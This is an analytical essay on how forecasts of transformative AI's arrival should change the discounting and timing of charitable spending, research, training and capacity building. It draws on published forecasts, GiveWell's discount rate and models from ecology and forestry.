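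Their own explanation is that a reward may come earlier than expected. Suppose their blackbird can watch one of two bushes. The raspberries are worth 10 units and should ripen in five days, and the blackberries are worth 13.2 units and should ripen in ten. The crows' hazard rate is 10% a day, and each bush starts with a 5% chance per day of ripening early. At first the blackberries have a slightly higher expected value, 6.6 units compared with 6.5 for the raspberries. If neither bush has ripened after four days, much of the chance of an early harvest has gone. This lowers the value of the blackberries more, because the bird may still have to wait six days for them. Their expected value is now 8.2 units, compared with 9.1 for the raspberries, so the bird should switch. This reversal is sensible, and the bird would have no reason to prevent it in advance.

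The habit becomes a mistake in settings where rewards never come early. In such laboratory experiments, many pigeons that chose the larger, later reward switched to the smaller one when they had the chance. Over many rounds, a large share of these birds learned to peck a key that removed the opportunity to switch. A planner who abandons long projects whenever they show no early success could ask whether early success was ever a real possibility. If it wasn't, she is giving up out of impatience, not because she has learned something about the project.

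### The hazards in published forecasts

Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which Ord reports, gave AI that at least matches top human experts a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after that, leaving 24% for later. Part of the drop from 35% to 13% reflects the smaller probability that the AI still hasn't arrived by then. If it hasn't arrived by the end of the current term, the chance for the next is 35 out of the remaining 72, or about 49%. If it hasn't arrived by the end of that term either, the chance for the following one is 13 out of 37, or about 35%. Counting the rest of the current term as three years, the hazards for the three terms are about 11%, 17% and 11% a year.

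In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* for an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which is AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The table shows the average yearly hazards implied by their dates and by those Ord gives for himself and Kokotajlo.

| Forecaster and event | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | Hazard up to the 10% date | From 10% to 50% | From 50% to 90% |
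|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, transformative AI | 2029, 2038, about 2126 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026, AI as good as top experts | 2027, 2030, about 2051 | 11% | 20% | 8% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026, automated coder | Jan 2027, Nov 2027, Apr 2030 | 25% | 71% | 67% |
| Halstead, August 2026, automated coder | Jan 2027, Jan 2029, Jan 2050 | 25% | 29% | 8% |
| Lifland, August 2026, automated coder | Jun 2027, Jan 2030, Oct 2070 | 13% | 23% | 4% |

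(A hazard of 71% that lasted a full year would mean a 51% chance of arrival in that year.)

In every row the hazard rises and then falls, though the fall in Kokotajlo's August forecast is slight. The rise makes sense if AI still has some way to go. The later fall follows from Sozou's argument, because a forecaster who reaches 2035 without the event will have to conclude that part of her picture of AI was wrong. Halstead deliberately builds such doubt into his forecast. His model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he explains that he thought this overconfident, partly because of problems the model might have missed, and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The change cuts his average hazard for 2030 to 2035 from about 22% to 14%.

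The panel surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects a much longer wait. Panellists forecast the year when most of them will agree that AI can outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their median at about 2057. The implied hazard is about 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% or 2.7% until 2065, and 2% for the rest of the century.

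Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved sharply the other way in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That is a hazard of between 38% and 92% a year, compared with about 11% for much the same event in Kokotajlo's forecast earlier in the year. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

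Sozou's planner learns only from the fact that the event hasn't happened, so her estimate of the hazard can only fall. AI forecasters can also watch how quickly transformative AI is approaching, so their estimates can jump. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), nearly all the forecasters it covers moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved it earlier again.

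Different definitions can't explain most of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures forecasters. The panel's event requires a product on sale at a limited price and general agreement that it has arrived, which could add some years. But it requires less ability, because matching a very good professional is easier than beating the best expert. Unlike the panel, Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A planner who sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out arrival before 2028 should cut the middle figure of 50% to 35%.

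The panel's recent record is a reason to give its forecasts less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. This is mainly evidence that the panel's hazard for the next few years is too low. It is weaker evidence about the 2050s, when the forecasts depend more on whether some obstacle stops AI short of the event.

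Ord suggests that mixing several experts' forecasts is a reasonable approach for planners. Suppose the donor treats the two events as the same and gives equal credence to the panel's hazard rate of 1.7% a year and to the 61% a year implied by a 50% chance before 2028. Her estimate of the hazard rate today is then about 31% a year. If three years pass without the event, her estimate should fall to about 10%, and after five years to just under 5%, unless she has seen other signs that the event is close.

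## Which benefits does the event cancel, and which survive it?

Ord discounted the value of his book by a fifth because he assumed that transformative AI would make it pointless. The same forecast would have given him little reason to discount a project to record the last speakers of a dying language, because people could listen to the recordings before or after AI arrived.

### One forecast, four weights

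Ord's dates for transformative AI imply a 10% chance within three years, 50% within twelve and 90% within a hundred. We assume that the hazard is constant between one date and the next, and that pure time preference is zero. Anyone with a positive rate of pure time preference, δ, can multiply each weight by e^(−δt).

The researcher's testing service stops doing good at the event, so its output in year t gets the ordinary hazard discount, S(t).

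An emergency plan for the first weeks of the event is different. The plan does no good before then, and officials who start writing it afterwards will be too late. All that matters is how good the plan is on the day, so being ready in year t gets the weight f(t), the chance per year that the event happens then. If P(t) is the quality of the plan at time t, its expected value is

∫ f(t) P(t) dt

Models that choose spending to maximise preparedness when the event arrives start from the same integral. A plan that officials finish in year five and then keep up to date has a 79% chance of being ready in time. Finishing it a year earlier would help only if the event came during that year. A plan that went out of date after two years would have a 10% chance of being used if it covered years five to seven, but less than 2% if it covered years twenty to twenty-two. A planner who knew the event would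 come in exactly seven years would give full weight to a plan finished in year six and none to one finished in year eight. When the date is uncertain, the planner should treat the forecast as a spread of possible deadlines.

The recordings keep their full weight at every date, provided the event leaves somebody to listen to them.

Some resources are useful only after the event. In *Coefficient Giving RFP*, a call for grant proposals from the funder Coefficient Giving, Mousa (2026) suggests paying a small team to design an institution that would bring the benefits of AI to the world's poor. It would have little to distribute until those benefits existed. Its work in year t therefore gets the weight 1 − S(t), the chance that the event has already happened, which grows if the event seems nearer. In year ten, this weight is 43% on Ord's dates and 63% with a constant hazard and a seven-year median.

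| Years from now | Testing service: S(t) | Emergency plan: f(t), per year | Recordings | Institution for afterwards: 1 − S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 3.4% | 100% | 3% |
| 5 | 79% | 5.2% | 100% | 21% |
| 10 | 57% | 3.7% | 100% | 43% |
| 20 | 43% | 0.8% | 100% | 57% |
| 50 | 25% | 0.5% | 100% | 75% |

Many benefits would lose only part of their value. If the event would leave a share v of a benefit's value, the weight in year t is

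S(t) + (1 − S(t)) × v

The testing service has a v of 0 and the recordings have a v of 1. A benefit that would keep half its value has a weight of 72% in year twenty. The share v is an average over good and bad outcomes. If there were a one in ten chance that AI left nobody alive, v for the recordings would be 0.9 and their weight in year twenty would be 94%. The share can also exceed 1 if the event would make a benefit more valuable. In the long run the weight settles near v instead of falling towards zero, so no constant yearly rate can match it for long.

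### GiveWell's 4%

In an internal note, GiveWell (2020) built its 4% discount rate from three parts: 1.7% because people will be richer later, 0.9% because gains such as better nutrition and lower stress build on themselves, and 1.4% for "temporal uncertainty". It set pure time preference at zero. The 1.4% was a judgement about how often an unforeseen event, such as a major change in economic structure, a catastrophe or political instability, would stop a benefit from arriving. James Snowden, the main researcher, recommended the total of 4%. His colleague Caitlin McGugan preferred 6%, although she thought 4% reasonable.

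GiveWell applied the 4% to extra income and did not discount deaths averted. The rate therefore mattered a lot for deworming, whose estimated benefit is largely higher earnings when the treated children grow up. In a 2022 review for the charity analysts SoGive, Joshi raised the rate in GiveWell's model from 4% to 5%, which cut the deworming charities' estimated cost-effectiveness by 17% to 19%. The estimate fell by about 5% for the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and by 0.1% for Helen Keller's vitamin A programme. At a rate of 10%, one deworming charity, the SCI Foundation, fell from 13.5 times as cost-effective as giving people cash to 4.3 times.

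The 2022 post *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that AI forecasts implied 1.9% to 3.8% for the uncertainty component alone. It suggested a total of 7%, reached by replacing 1.4% with 3.8% and rounding the 2.4-point increase up to 3 to allow for wars, pandemics and other upheavals. That autumn, Joshi estimated the same component at 2.3%, including 1 point for pandemics and only 0.1 for AI.

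The two AI figures differ mainly because they describe different events. Joshi started from Ord's older estimate of a one in ten chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. The post's figure covers any AI that would transform the world, including AI that made everybody better off. The lower figure suits benefits that would survive a good outcome, such as a child's life, and the higher one suits benefits that any transformation would cancel. Readers who replied to the post made much the same distinction. One suggested discounting life-saving work only for the risk of extinction or global catastrophe, but accepted that extra income would matter less if the recipients also gained from AI. Another thought that any delay before AI reached the poorest countries would change the numbers by only a few per cent.

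At GiveWell's rate of 1.4%, extra earnings in year twenty keep 76% of their value. Under the formula, someone who shares Ord's forecast can justify that weight only by assuming that 57% of the benefit would survive AI (v = 57%) and that nothing else threatens it. With a seven-year median, v has to be 72%. These are demanding assumptions for a programme that works by raising adult wages.

The later reviews barely addressed this question. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, which GiveWell commissioned in 2023, tentatively kept the 1.4%, with low confidence. It compared the figure with other organisations' allowances for death, extinction and catastrophe, but not with forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. Rethink Priorities recommended a total of 4.3%, because it expected faster economic growth and had corrected a small error in the growth term. By then, GiveWell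 was discounting health benefits too, but only for temporal uncertainty.

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published three evaluations of the review in January 2026. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the evaluators broadly supported zero pure time preference but disagreed with parts of the treatment of health benefits and of curvature. They also point out that GiveWell's 4% discount rate applies to proportional gains in consumption, so a 10% rise next year counts for 4% less than a 10% rise now. If people are 3% richer next year, a fixed sum of money is also a smaller proportion of their consumption, so the discount rate on money is over 7%. This explains part of the gap between GiveWell's rate and the 10% to 12% that, according to Joshi, bodies such as the World Bank use.

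*Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) supported the move from 4% to 4.3% but noted enormous uncertainty. *Evaluation 2* (2026) considered the two rates equally reasonable, since the right rates for different regions probably differ by more than 0.3 percentage points. Moving from the lower AI forecast to the higher one changes the rate by 1.9 points, more than six times as much as the move to 4.3%.

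GiveWell was still using 4% at the time of the 2023 review. Its general account of its cost-effectiveness estimates, updated in September (GiveWell, 2026), doesn't state a discount rate, so it doesn't show whether GiveWell still uses 4%. The rate probably matters less to GiveWell's main recommendations than it once did. Its top charities now provide malaria medicine, bed nets, vitamin A and incentives for vaccination, and in Joshi's test each of these programmes lost less than 5% when the rate rose by a percentage point. A better way to allow for AI would be to change the model of what happens to each benefit. *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, a companion to the 2022 post, takes a step towards this by recommending a range of possible rates, but a range still applies the same weights to extra earnings whatever AI does to wages.

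### Does every outcome favour helping poor people soon?

*Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) argues that donors can avoid forecasting the effects of AI, because good and bad outcomes both favour giving to global health now. If superintelligence comes soon and goes horribly, the donor will not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help that badly.

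A much larger funder has acted partly on this reasoning. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a commitment nearly six times the $175 million planned for the year. The funder's main reason was that it expected more money from other donors later. Its secondary reason was that safe transformative AI could make the world "massively richer" and reduce the need for this kind of giving.

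The argument is strongest for help that works quickly. A bed net that prevents a death this year delivers much of its benefit before most of the possible arrival dates. A deworming pill bought this year may not raise earnings until the 2040s, so buying it soon does not avoid the risk that the event comes first. *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* makes this point about programmes that raise incomes over many years, for readers who expect AI to go well and cause very fast growth.

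Longer lives would strengthen the case for the bed net. Suppose that saving a child would give her sixty more years in an ordinary world, but that there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in year twelve and another 10% chance that it leads to medicine that gives her 560 more years. Her expected gain is then 0.1 × 12 + 0.1 × 560 + 0.8 × 60, or about 105 years. She can benefit from the medicine only if she lives until it arrives, which is a further reason to save her now. But more than half of the total comes from the guess about very long lives, and nobody has good evidence for the 10% or the 560 years. A donor who takes such numbers seriously also has to compare bed nets with work on making AI go well, since that work would affect the same gain for everybody.

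The argument is weaker if AI reaches poor countries late. Mousa describes how AI could speed up drug design while clinical trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing remained slow, so treatments might exist for years before poor patients could get them. AI could also hurt poor countries by automating the remote services they sell abroad and by drawing factories back to rich countries. Suppose any gains reach a country ten years after the event. Extra earnings there in year twenty then lose their value only if the event comes within the next ten years, so their weight rises from 43% to 57%. The delay also means people would still need a donor's help in 2040.

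Caleb Maresca worried that AI might replace most human labour, leaving billions of people without work or savings while capital earned high returns. Someone who had saved could then give more when people needed it most. Tristan Cook thought money would more likely be useless after superintelligence and favoured spending faster, though he called dumping money at the last minute "a bit silly".

Whether the donor should wait depends partly on how much good a pound would do after the event. Her £100,000 grows to about £163,000 in ten years at 5% a year. On Ord's dates, there is a 57% chance that the event won't have happened by then. Assuming a pound would do as much good in that case as it does now, that chance alone makes waiting worth 93% of giving today. Waiting is then better if a pound after the event does at least a tenth as much good as a pound now. If the best opportunities were getting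 2% worse each year anyway, it would have to do about a third as much. With a seven-year median and no such decline, it would have to do nearly two-fifths as much. In both of ScienceMon's outcomes, a pound after the event does roughly no good, but the donor also has to consider a world in which AI has changed a great deal and poor people still need money. The argument settles her choice only if she thinks that world is unlikely.

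### Slow research that AI could continue

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that research that needs twenty years can still be a good choice for someone who expects transformative AI in five, because AI systems may be able to finish work that people leave incomplete. His main example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. People might not produce anything practical from it for decades.

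Nesov considers the first AI systems capable of alignment research, which is research into making AI do what people intend. Somebody will have to tell these systems what to work on. A half-finished theory can help, because a researcher who understands the problem can write a better request and judge whether the AI is pursuing it sensibly. Without such theories, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which directions are promising. So an unfinished theory can have value when AI takes over the work, even if it would have been useless to people working alone. This argument does not require a large chance that AI will arrive late. Of the four cases, Nesov treats slow research as something like the emergency plan, because its value depends on how far it has progressed when the event happens.

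One objection is that capable AI might quickly redo the work. If a researcher spends three years on a theory and AI systems then do such research a hundred times faster than she can, her work has saved them about eleven days. Those days may be valuable during a crisis, but saving them would not normally justify a decade of training. Nesov's strongest reply is that her contribution was to know which question to ask. An AI might prove her theorems in an afternoon without recognizing why they would be useful. A researcher who accepts this should probably spend more time clarifying the problem and recording why some approaches fail, and less on long proofs that a machine could supply.

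Charbel-Raphaël, commenting on the post, thought short timelines would still cut the usefulness of this research by a factor of about ten. Deep theory takes time away from testing existing systems and from policy work. A mistaken theory could also lead the AI in the wrong direction, and people who already do slow research have a motive to believe it will remain useful. David Manheim supported Nesov, partly because the first roughly human-level AI might still be far from superintelligence, which would leave more time than people assume.

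If a benefit stops completely at the event, the discount is even larger than this tenfold cut. With a constant hazard and a median of four years until the event, such a benefit keeps only 3% of its value if it is due in twenty years, compared with about 10% under Charbel-Raphaël's estimate. In practice, the disagreement is mostly about what else the researcher could do. A factor of ten is probably decisive if she would be equally good at testing a system that a company is about to release, but it may not be if her only real talent is for decision theory.

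### Quick and slow work for animals

In 2026, animal welfare donors debated whether to move money towards projects that produce results sooner. Several donors and advocates had already done so because they expected transformative AI soon. Campaigns to have shrimp stunned before slaughter can help animals within a few years. Research into wild animal welfare, such as Wild Animal Initiative's, may need fifteen years or more before anyone can act on it.

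Critics of the shift replied that a slow project can still be the better choice if it would do enough good. If a quick project has a 50% chance of paying off before the world changes and a slow one has a 10% chance, the slow one has to do five times as much good if it pays off to be worth as much. The critics thought few people would give less than a 10% chance that the world goes ten years without drastic change. Nobody knows the value of research on wild animals to within a factor of five, so there is plenty of room to disagree about which project is better.

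AI may also be a smaller part of the risk than it seems. Research on wild animals needs steady funding, stable politics, governments that listen to evidence, and people who continue to influence natural environments. Suppose a project depends on five such conditions, each with a 98% chance of lasting another year. The chance that all five last for fifteen years is about 22% before considering AI. Including AI, using Ord's forecast, lowers it to about 10%. A donor who switches to quick projects after hearing about AI may therefore have already had good reasons to switch. One rough judgement in the debate was that AI makes quick projects three or four times as attractive relative to slow ones.

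Some donors may prefer quick projects because they dislike a high chance of achieving nothing. They might refuse to fund a project with a 5% chance of success even if its expected value were higher than a quick project's. This resembles Bommier's aversion to gambling with the total. It has little to do with when the event will come, since a donor can feel the same about a risky project that would finish next year.

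The benefits of animal welfare work could also last beyond the event. Maresca argued that AI might go well for people without going well for animals, in which case animals would still need advocates. This is a stronger reason to keep some experienced people and money in reserve than to choose particular projects now in the hope of shaping a world that nobody understands yet. A large funder could pay a small amount to keep the study of wild animal welfare going, because restarting a field is expensive. But it should check that its estimate of the field's value doesn't already include the chance that the research becomes useful later, or it will count that chance twice.

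### Counting AI twice

The same mistake is easy to make with wealth. GiveWell's 1.7% covers rising incomes, and its 1.4% covers major changes in economic structure. An analyst who raised the 1.4% because AI might transform the economy, and then raised the 1.7% because AI would speed up growth, could be discounting twice for the same increase in wealth.

Suppose that transformative AI would make everybody ten times richer. GiveWell uses a curvature of 1.59 for its growth term and measures gains as proportions, so a given percentage rise in income would then be worth 10^(−0.59), or about 26%, of what it is worth now. With a 43% chance that AI hasn't arrived by year twenty, the right weight on a rise in earnings that year is 43% + 57% × 26%, or about 58%, leaving ordinary growth aside. An analyst who counted AI twice might cut the benefit to 43% because AI may have arrived, then multiply by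 26% because AI will have made everyone rich, and get 11%. The second cut is a mistake because it applies the wealth AI would create to the futures in which AI hasn't arrived.

AI can also make future donors richer. Coefficient Giving said that much of the new money it expected depended on "extremely volatile assets", which it did not name. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* takes these to be AI wealth and concludes that such wealth and short timelines now determine the budgets for bed nets and vaccinations. Extra donors use up the best opportunities, and AI itself may reduce the need. A funder can reasonably count both effects, but they are likely to occur together, so she should not treat them as independent.

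For example, suppose that AI has a 43% chance of arriving within ten years. If it does, reduced need will cut the good a pound does to a fifth, and a rush of new donors will halve that to a tenth. Otherwise nothing changes. A pound spent in year ten is then worth 57% + 43% × 10%, or 61%, of a pound spent today, before any investment return. A funder who averaged each effect separately and multiplied the results would get 51% and favour early spending more than she should.

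In practice, donors' wealth may change well before transformative AI arrives, since shares in AI companies can rise or crash years earlier. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says its future funding is as likely to be much larger than expected as it is to be low or zero. If AI stalled and the shares crashed, donors would have less money and poor people would need it as much as before, so neither reason for spending early would hold.

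## When does building capacity beat doing the work now?

Suppose a project would pay off after d years, and the event would cancel its benefit. To beat an option that pays off at once, the project has to do at least

1 / (S(d) × e^(−δd))

times as much good. Ord's book needs five years and has a one in five chance of coming too late, so with no pure time preference it has to be 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as good as whatever he could do immediately. A δ of 1% raises this to 1.31.

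In *Broad timelines*, Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI. He reasons that people's best option is often several times as good as their second best. His guess looks cautious by the break-even test alone, since on his dates a ten-year project needs to be only 1.75 times as good as the quicker one. But he also thinks direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours the quicker option.

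The table gives the required ratio for several forecasts, with δ set to zero. The last row is for the donor who gives equal credence to the expert panel's annual hazard of 1.7% and the 61% implied by a 50% chance before 2028.

| Forecast | Pays off in 2 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's dates | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1.75 |
| Constant hazard, seven-year median | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.7 |
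| Constant hazard of 30% | 1.82 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Even credence in 1.7% and 61% | 1.59 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The donor should require a lot from a two-year project, but she needs to require little more from a ten-year project than from a five-year one. If the event hasn't come within five years, the panel was probably right, so the next five years are fairly safe.

### Training and the PhD

Training delays all of the researcher's later work. With a constant hazard λ, she can expect 1/λ years of work before the event if she starts now, and e^(−2λ)/λ years if she trains for two years first. To break even, the training must therefore multiply her productivity by e^(2λ), which is a gain of 22% at a hazard of 10% a year and 82% at 30%.

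These figures assume that she would otherwise work until the event, however late it came. In a thirty-year career with no event, two years of training must raise her productivity by 7% to break even, because she has only 28 years left to use it. On Ord's dates the figure is 13%. If she shares Ord's forecast, the chance of transformative AI raises the required gain by only six percentage points.

Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, applied the test to a six-year doctorate. Metaculus forecasts at the time put a 9% chance on the AI in question already existing and a 41% chance on it arriving after January 2029. If work after its arrival were worthless, a six-year delay would leave a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value. To make up for the delay, the doctorate would have to make the rest of the career about 2.2 times as good. Lawsen, then a careers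 adviser, thought that a person's fit with a particular doctorate could easily matter more than that.

He also objected to treating a doctorate as six years without useful work, since many students do research that matters. If the median time to the deadline is seven years, work delayed by six years must normally be 1.8 times as good to make up for the delay. If the student does half as much good during the doctorate as she would have done in a job, her later work needs to be only 1.4 times as good.

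One reader objected that the calculation values a year of work the same whenever it happens. The field of AI safety was growing by perhaps 40% a year, so an early recruit or result could influence many more people, and the reader thought a year of work might be worth three to ten times as much as a year of work a decade later. If the value of a year's work falls by 10% a year, the researcher should add 10 percentage points to her hazard rate, and her two years of training have to raise her productivity by 49% instead of 22%. Lawsen answered that some work becomes more valuable near the event, because people understand better what they are dealing with, and that a growing field full of beginners needs experienced leaders. Which effect is larger depends on the job. A student who hopes to lead a research group has more reason to train than one who hopes to recruit the field's next hundred members.

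A doctorate is also easier to leave than to enter, so a student can quit if transformative AI begins to look closer. This protects her somewhat, but if she changes her mind only when it arrives, she will have quit too late.

### Growth against hazard

Some capacity grows when nobody uses it. Money earns a return, for example. Suppose that a unit of capacity grows at rate g, that direct work uses it up, and that doubling the work doubles the good it does. Suppose also that the work is durable, so that once finished it stays useful until the event. A unit held until year t is then worth

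V(t) = e^(gt) × e^(−δt) × S(t)

seen from today, if pure time preference applies from the date of the work. The proportional growth of V is

g − δ − h(t)

so waiting a little longer pays as long as g exceeds h(t) + δ.

Suppose that the event is certain to happen within ten years and equally likely at any time in that period, that capacity grows by 20% a year, and that δ is zero. The hazard starts at 10% a year and rises to 20% after five years. The donor should let her capacity grow until then and use all of it. It will be 2.7 times as large and have an even chance of being in time, so its expected value is 36% higher than if she had used it at once. If the event were certain within five years instead of ten, the hazard would already be 20% and she should use her capacity immediately.

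With a constant hazard, the rule gives an all-or-nothing answer. The donor's capacity in this example grows at 20% a year, so if the hazard is 21% a year, she should use everything today. If it is 19%, she should wait, and since neither rate changes, she should keep waiting every year after that. The expected value of her capacity would keep rising while the chance that she ever helped anybody fell towards zero. A planner who reaches this conclusion should doubt that capacity can keep growing at 20%.

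Foresters have studied the same choice for capacity whose growth slows. A tree gains value until somebody cuts it down, but a fire may destroy it first. In *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing*, Reed and Apaloo consider when to thin a stand of trees. They show that if thinning doesn't affect the risk of fire, the forester can add the fire's hazard rate to her discount rate and then plan as though there were no risk. Leaving aside the value of the land for the next crop, a forester with a discount rate of 3% and a fire hazard of 2% should cut a stand when its growth slows to 5%.

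The rule compares today's growth with today's hazard, so it can give the wrong answer when the hazard is falling. The donor who gives equal credence to annual hazards of 1.7% and 61% faces a hazard of about 31% at first. If her capacity grows by 20% a year, she should use it now under this rule, and waiting two years would lose 6% of its expected value. But waiting five years would gain 31%, because if the hazard is 1.7%, the event is probably decades away. She should compare expected value across whole waiting periods, and then ask whether 20% growth could realistically last five years.

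### Why most plans should be a mixture

Diminishing returns also favor using some effort now and saving the rest. Suppose a team has 100 days of effort to divide between this year and next, saved effort grows by 20%, and the event has a 10% chance of coming in between. With constant returns, a saved day is worth 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, days used now, so the team should save all of them. If the good done in each year is instead proportional to the square root of the effort, the team should use 51 days now and save 49. If the chance of the event rose to 30%, the team should use all 100 days now under constant returns, but only 63 under diminishing returns. Models of how to spend a budget over many years apply the same principle.

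Direct work doesn't use up people and organisations the way spending uses up money. Biologists have solved this version of the problem for plants that live one year, which can use their energy to grow leaves, and so produce more energy, or to make seeds. *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?* (Johansson and Bolmgren, 2019) uses a classic model in which the plant does best to grow only leaves until a certain date and make only seeds afterwards. It should switch when one more unit of leaf would produce exactly one unit of seed before the season ends.

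An organisation can apply the rule to recruitment. If its staff could expand their number by 25% a year by doing nothing but recruiting and training, each new colleague takes four person-years of their time. With a known deadline, they should stop recruiting when four years remain, because a later recruit would do less than four years of work. With a constant hazard and no pure time preference, a recruit can expect to work for about ten years if the median time to the deadline is seven years, so recruiting her is worthwhile. At a hazard of 30% a year, she can expect to work for only 3.3 years, which is less than the time spent recruiting and training her. The condition is again that g exceeds λ + δ. If the hazard varies, the organisation should look at a recruit's expected remaining years of work instead of today's hazard.

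Uncertainty about the deadline is a weaker reason to mix capacity building with direct work than it may seem. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues, 2007) models bee colonies that first produce workers and then the males and queens that found the next generation. When the length of the season varied more, it was best to switch earlier, but the best switch was still abrupt unless the variation was extreme. The model measures success by the geometric mean of offspring across years, which is zero if any year produces none. Someone who cares only about the expected total has less reason to be so cautious.

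Diminishing returns have a more direct effect. *Twelve fundamental life histories evolving through allocation‐dependent fecundity and survival* discusses a model of longer-lived plants in which the share of energy spent on reproduction should rise gradually with age if extra investment brings diminishing returns. *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* lists random conditions and nonlinear returns of this kind as possible causes of a gradual change. Diminishing returns are common in charity work too. The first adviser on a neglected draft law may do far more good than the tenth, and a manager who has trained two students well may not have time for a third.

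### Work that goes stale

Some work is useful only if the event comes soon after it. A test designed for this year's AI systems may not work on those of 2032, and a briefing for one minister is of little use to her successor. *Broad timelines* warns against relying too much on projects tailored to the present, and points out that large language models did not exist nine years before it was published.

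Like the emergency plan that went out of date, such work gets the weight f(t). If capacity grows at rate g until the planner uses it, its value when used at time t is proportional to

e^((g − δ)t) × f(t)

and the best date satisfies

g − δ = −f′(t) / f(t)

where f′(t) is the slope of the arrival density. If capacity grows faster than δ, the left side is positive, so f must already be falling. The best date to do the work is therefore after the most likely date of the event.

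Waiting until after the density peaks makes sense despite the risk of being late. Near the peak the density is almost flat, so waiting a few more months barely reduces the chance that the work is timely, while capacity keeps growing. Further delay stops helping only when the density is falling as fast as capacity is growing.

Suppose the arrival density is a bell curve centred on year seven with a standard deviation of three years, g is 20% and δ is zero. For a bell curve, −f′/f is the distance past the centre divided by the square of the standard deviation, so the best date for perishable work is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 years after the centre, or year 8.8. Work done then is worth 20% more than work done in year seven. Durable work has to be ready before the arrival, and its rule, g = h(t), gives a best date of about year six, nearly three years earlier than for perishable work under the same assumptions.

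By year 8.8 there is a 73% chance that the event has already happened, in which case the planner's saved capacity is wasted. She accepts this risk because any other date for perishable work would probably miss the event too. The result assumes that she aims only to maximise the expected total, that she can't use the capacity for anything else, that returns are constant, that capacity grows at a constant rate, and that the event matters equally whenever it comes. If she could do more good when the event came early, the best date would be earlier.

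It also assumes that she gets no warning. If she expects to see clear signs a year ahead, she should usually keep the capacity ready and act when she sees them. Officials might also pay somebody to revise an emergency plan every year, which would keep it current and let them finish it sooner.

The formula can even give the worst date. Sozou's curve for an unknown hazard has a long tail, and its density falls at an ever slower percentage rate. With k at 10% and capacity growing by 10% a year, the formula gives year ten, when work is worth about a third less than today and also less than in year thirty. Ord's forecast also has a long tail. A planner with such a forecast should compare the value of several dates directly, and account for growth slowing down, instead of trusting the first date that satisfies the equation.

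### Ord's five considerations

Years before these AI forecasts, Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) when different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival do the most good. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, though the most eminent respondents said 2050. With those dates 25 to 35 years away, Ord recommended about a decade of building capacity and planning, followed by a greater focus on specific risks.

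Ord's main reason for waiting is nearsightedness. Somebody who spent ten years on one approach to AI safety might learn that another danger was more pressing, that other people would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools made it easy. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. This was a guess, and a shorter horizon weakens it. Researchers in 2026 can test systems that may closely resemble the ones that worry them, and they have fewer years left to learn more before acting. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for general resources such as money and political influence, because people can redirect them.

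Course setting, or working out whether an effort is heading in the right direction, is better done early. A three-month review that makes all later work 10% more productive is worth the time it takes at any constant hazard below 38% a year. Above that, the team probably won't have enough time left to benefit. A shorter horizon reduces the value of long strategic studies, although a quick check can still be worthwhile.

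Self-improvement is also better started early, since a skill learned young has more years of use. Ord counts better management as self-improvement, along with anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse, provided the improvement lasts and needs little upkeep. By the break-even test, a weekend course in time management is worth taking under almost any forecast of the deadline, but a second degree may not be.

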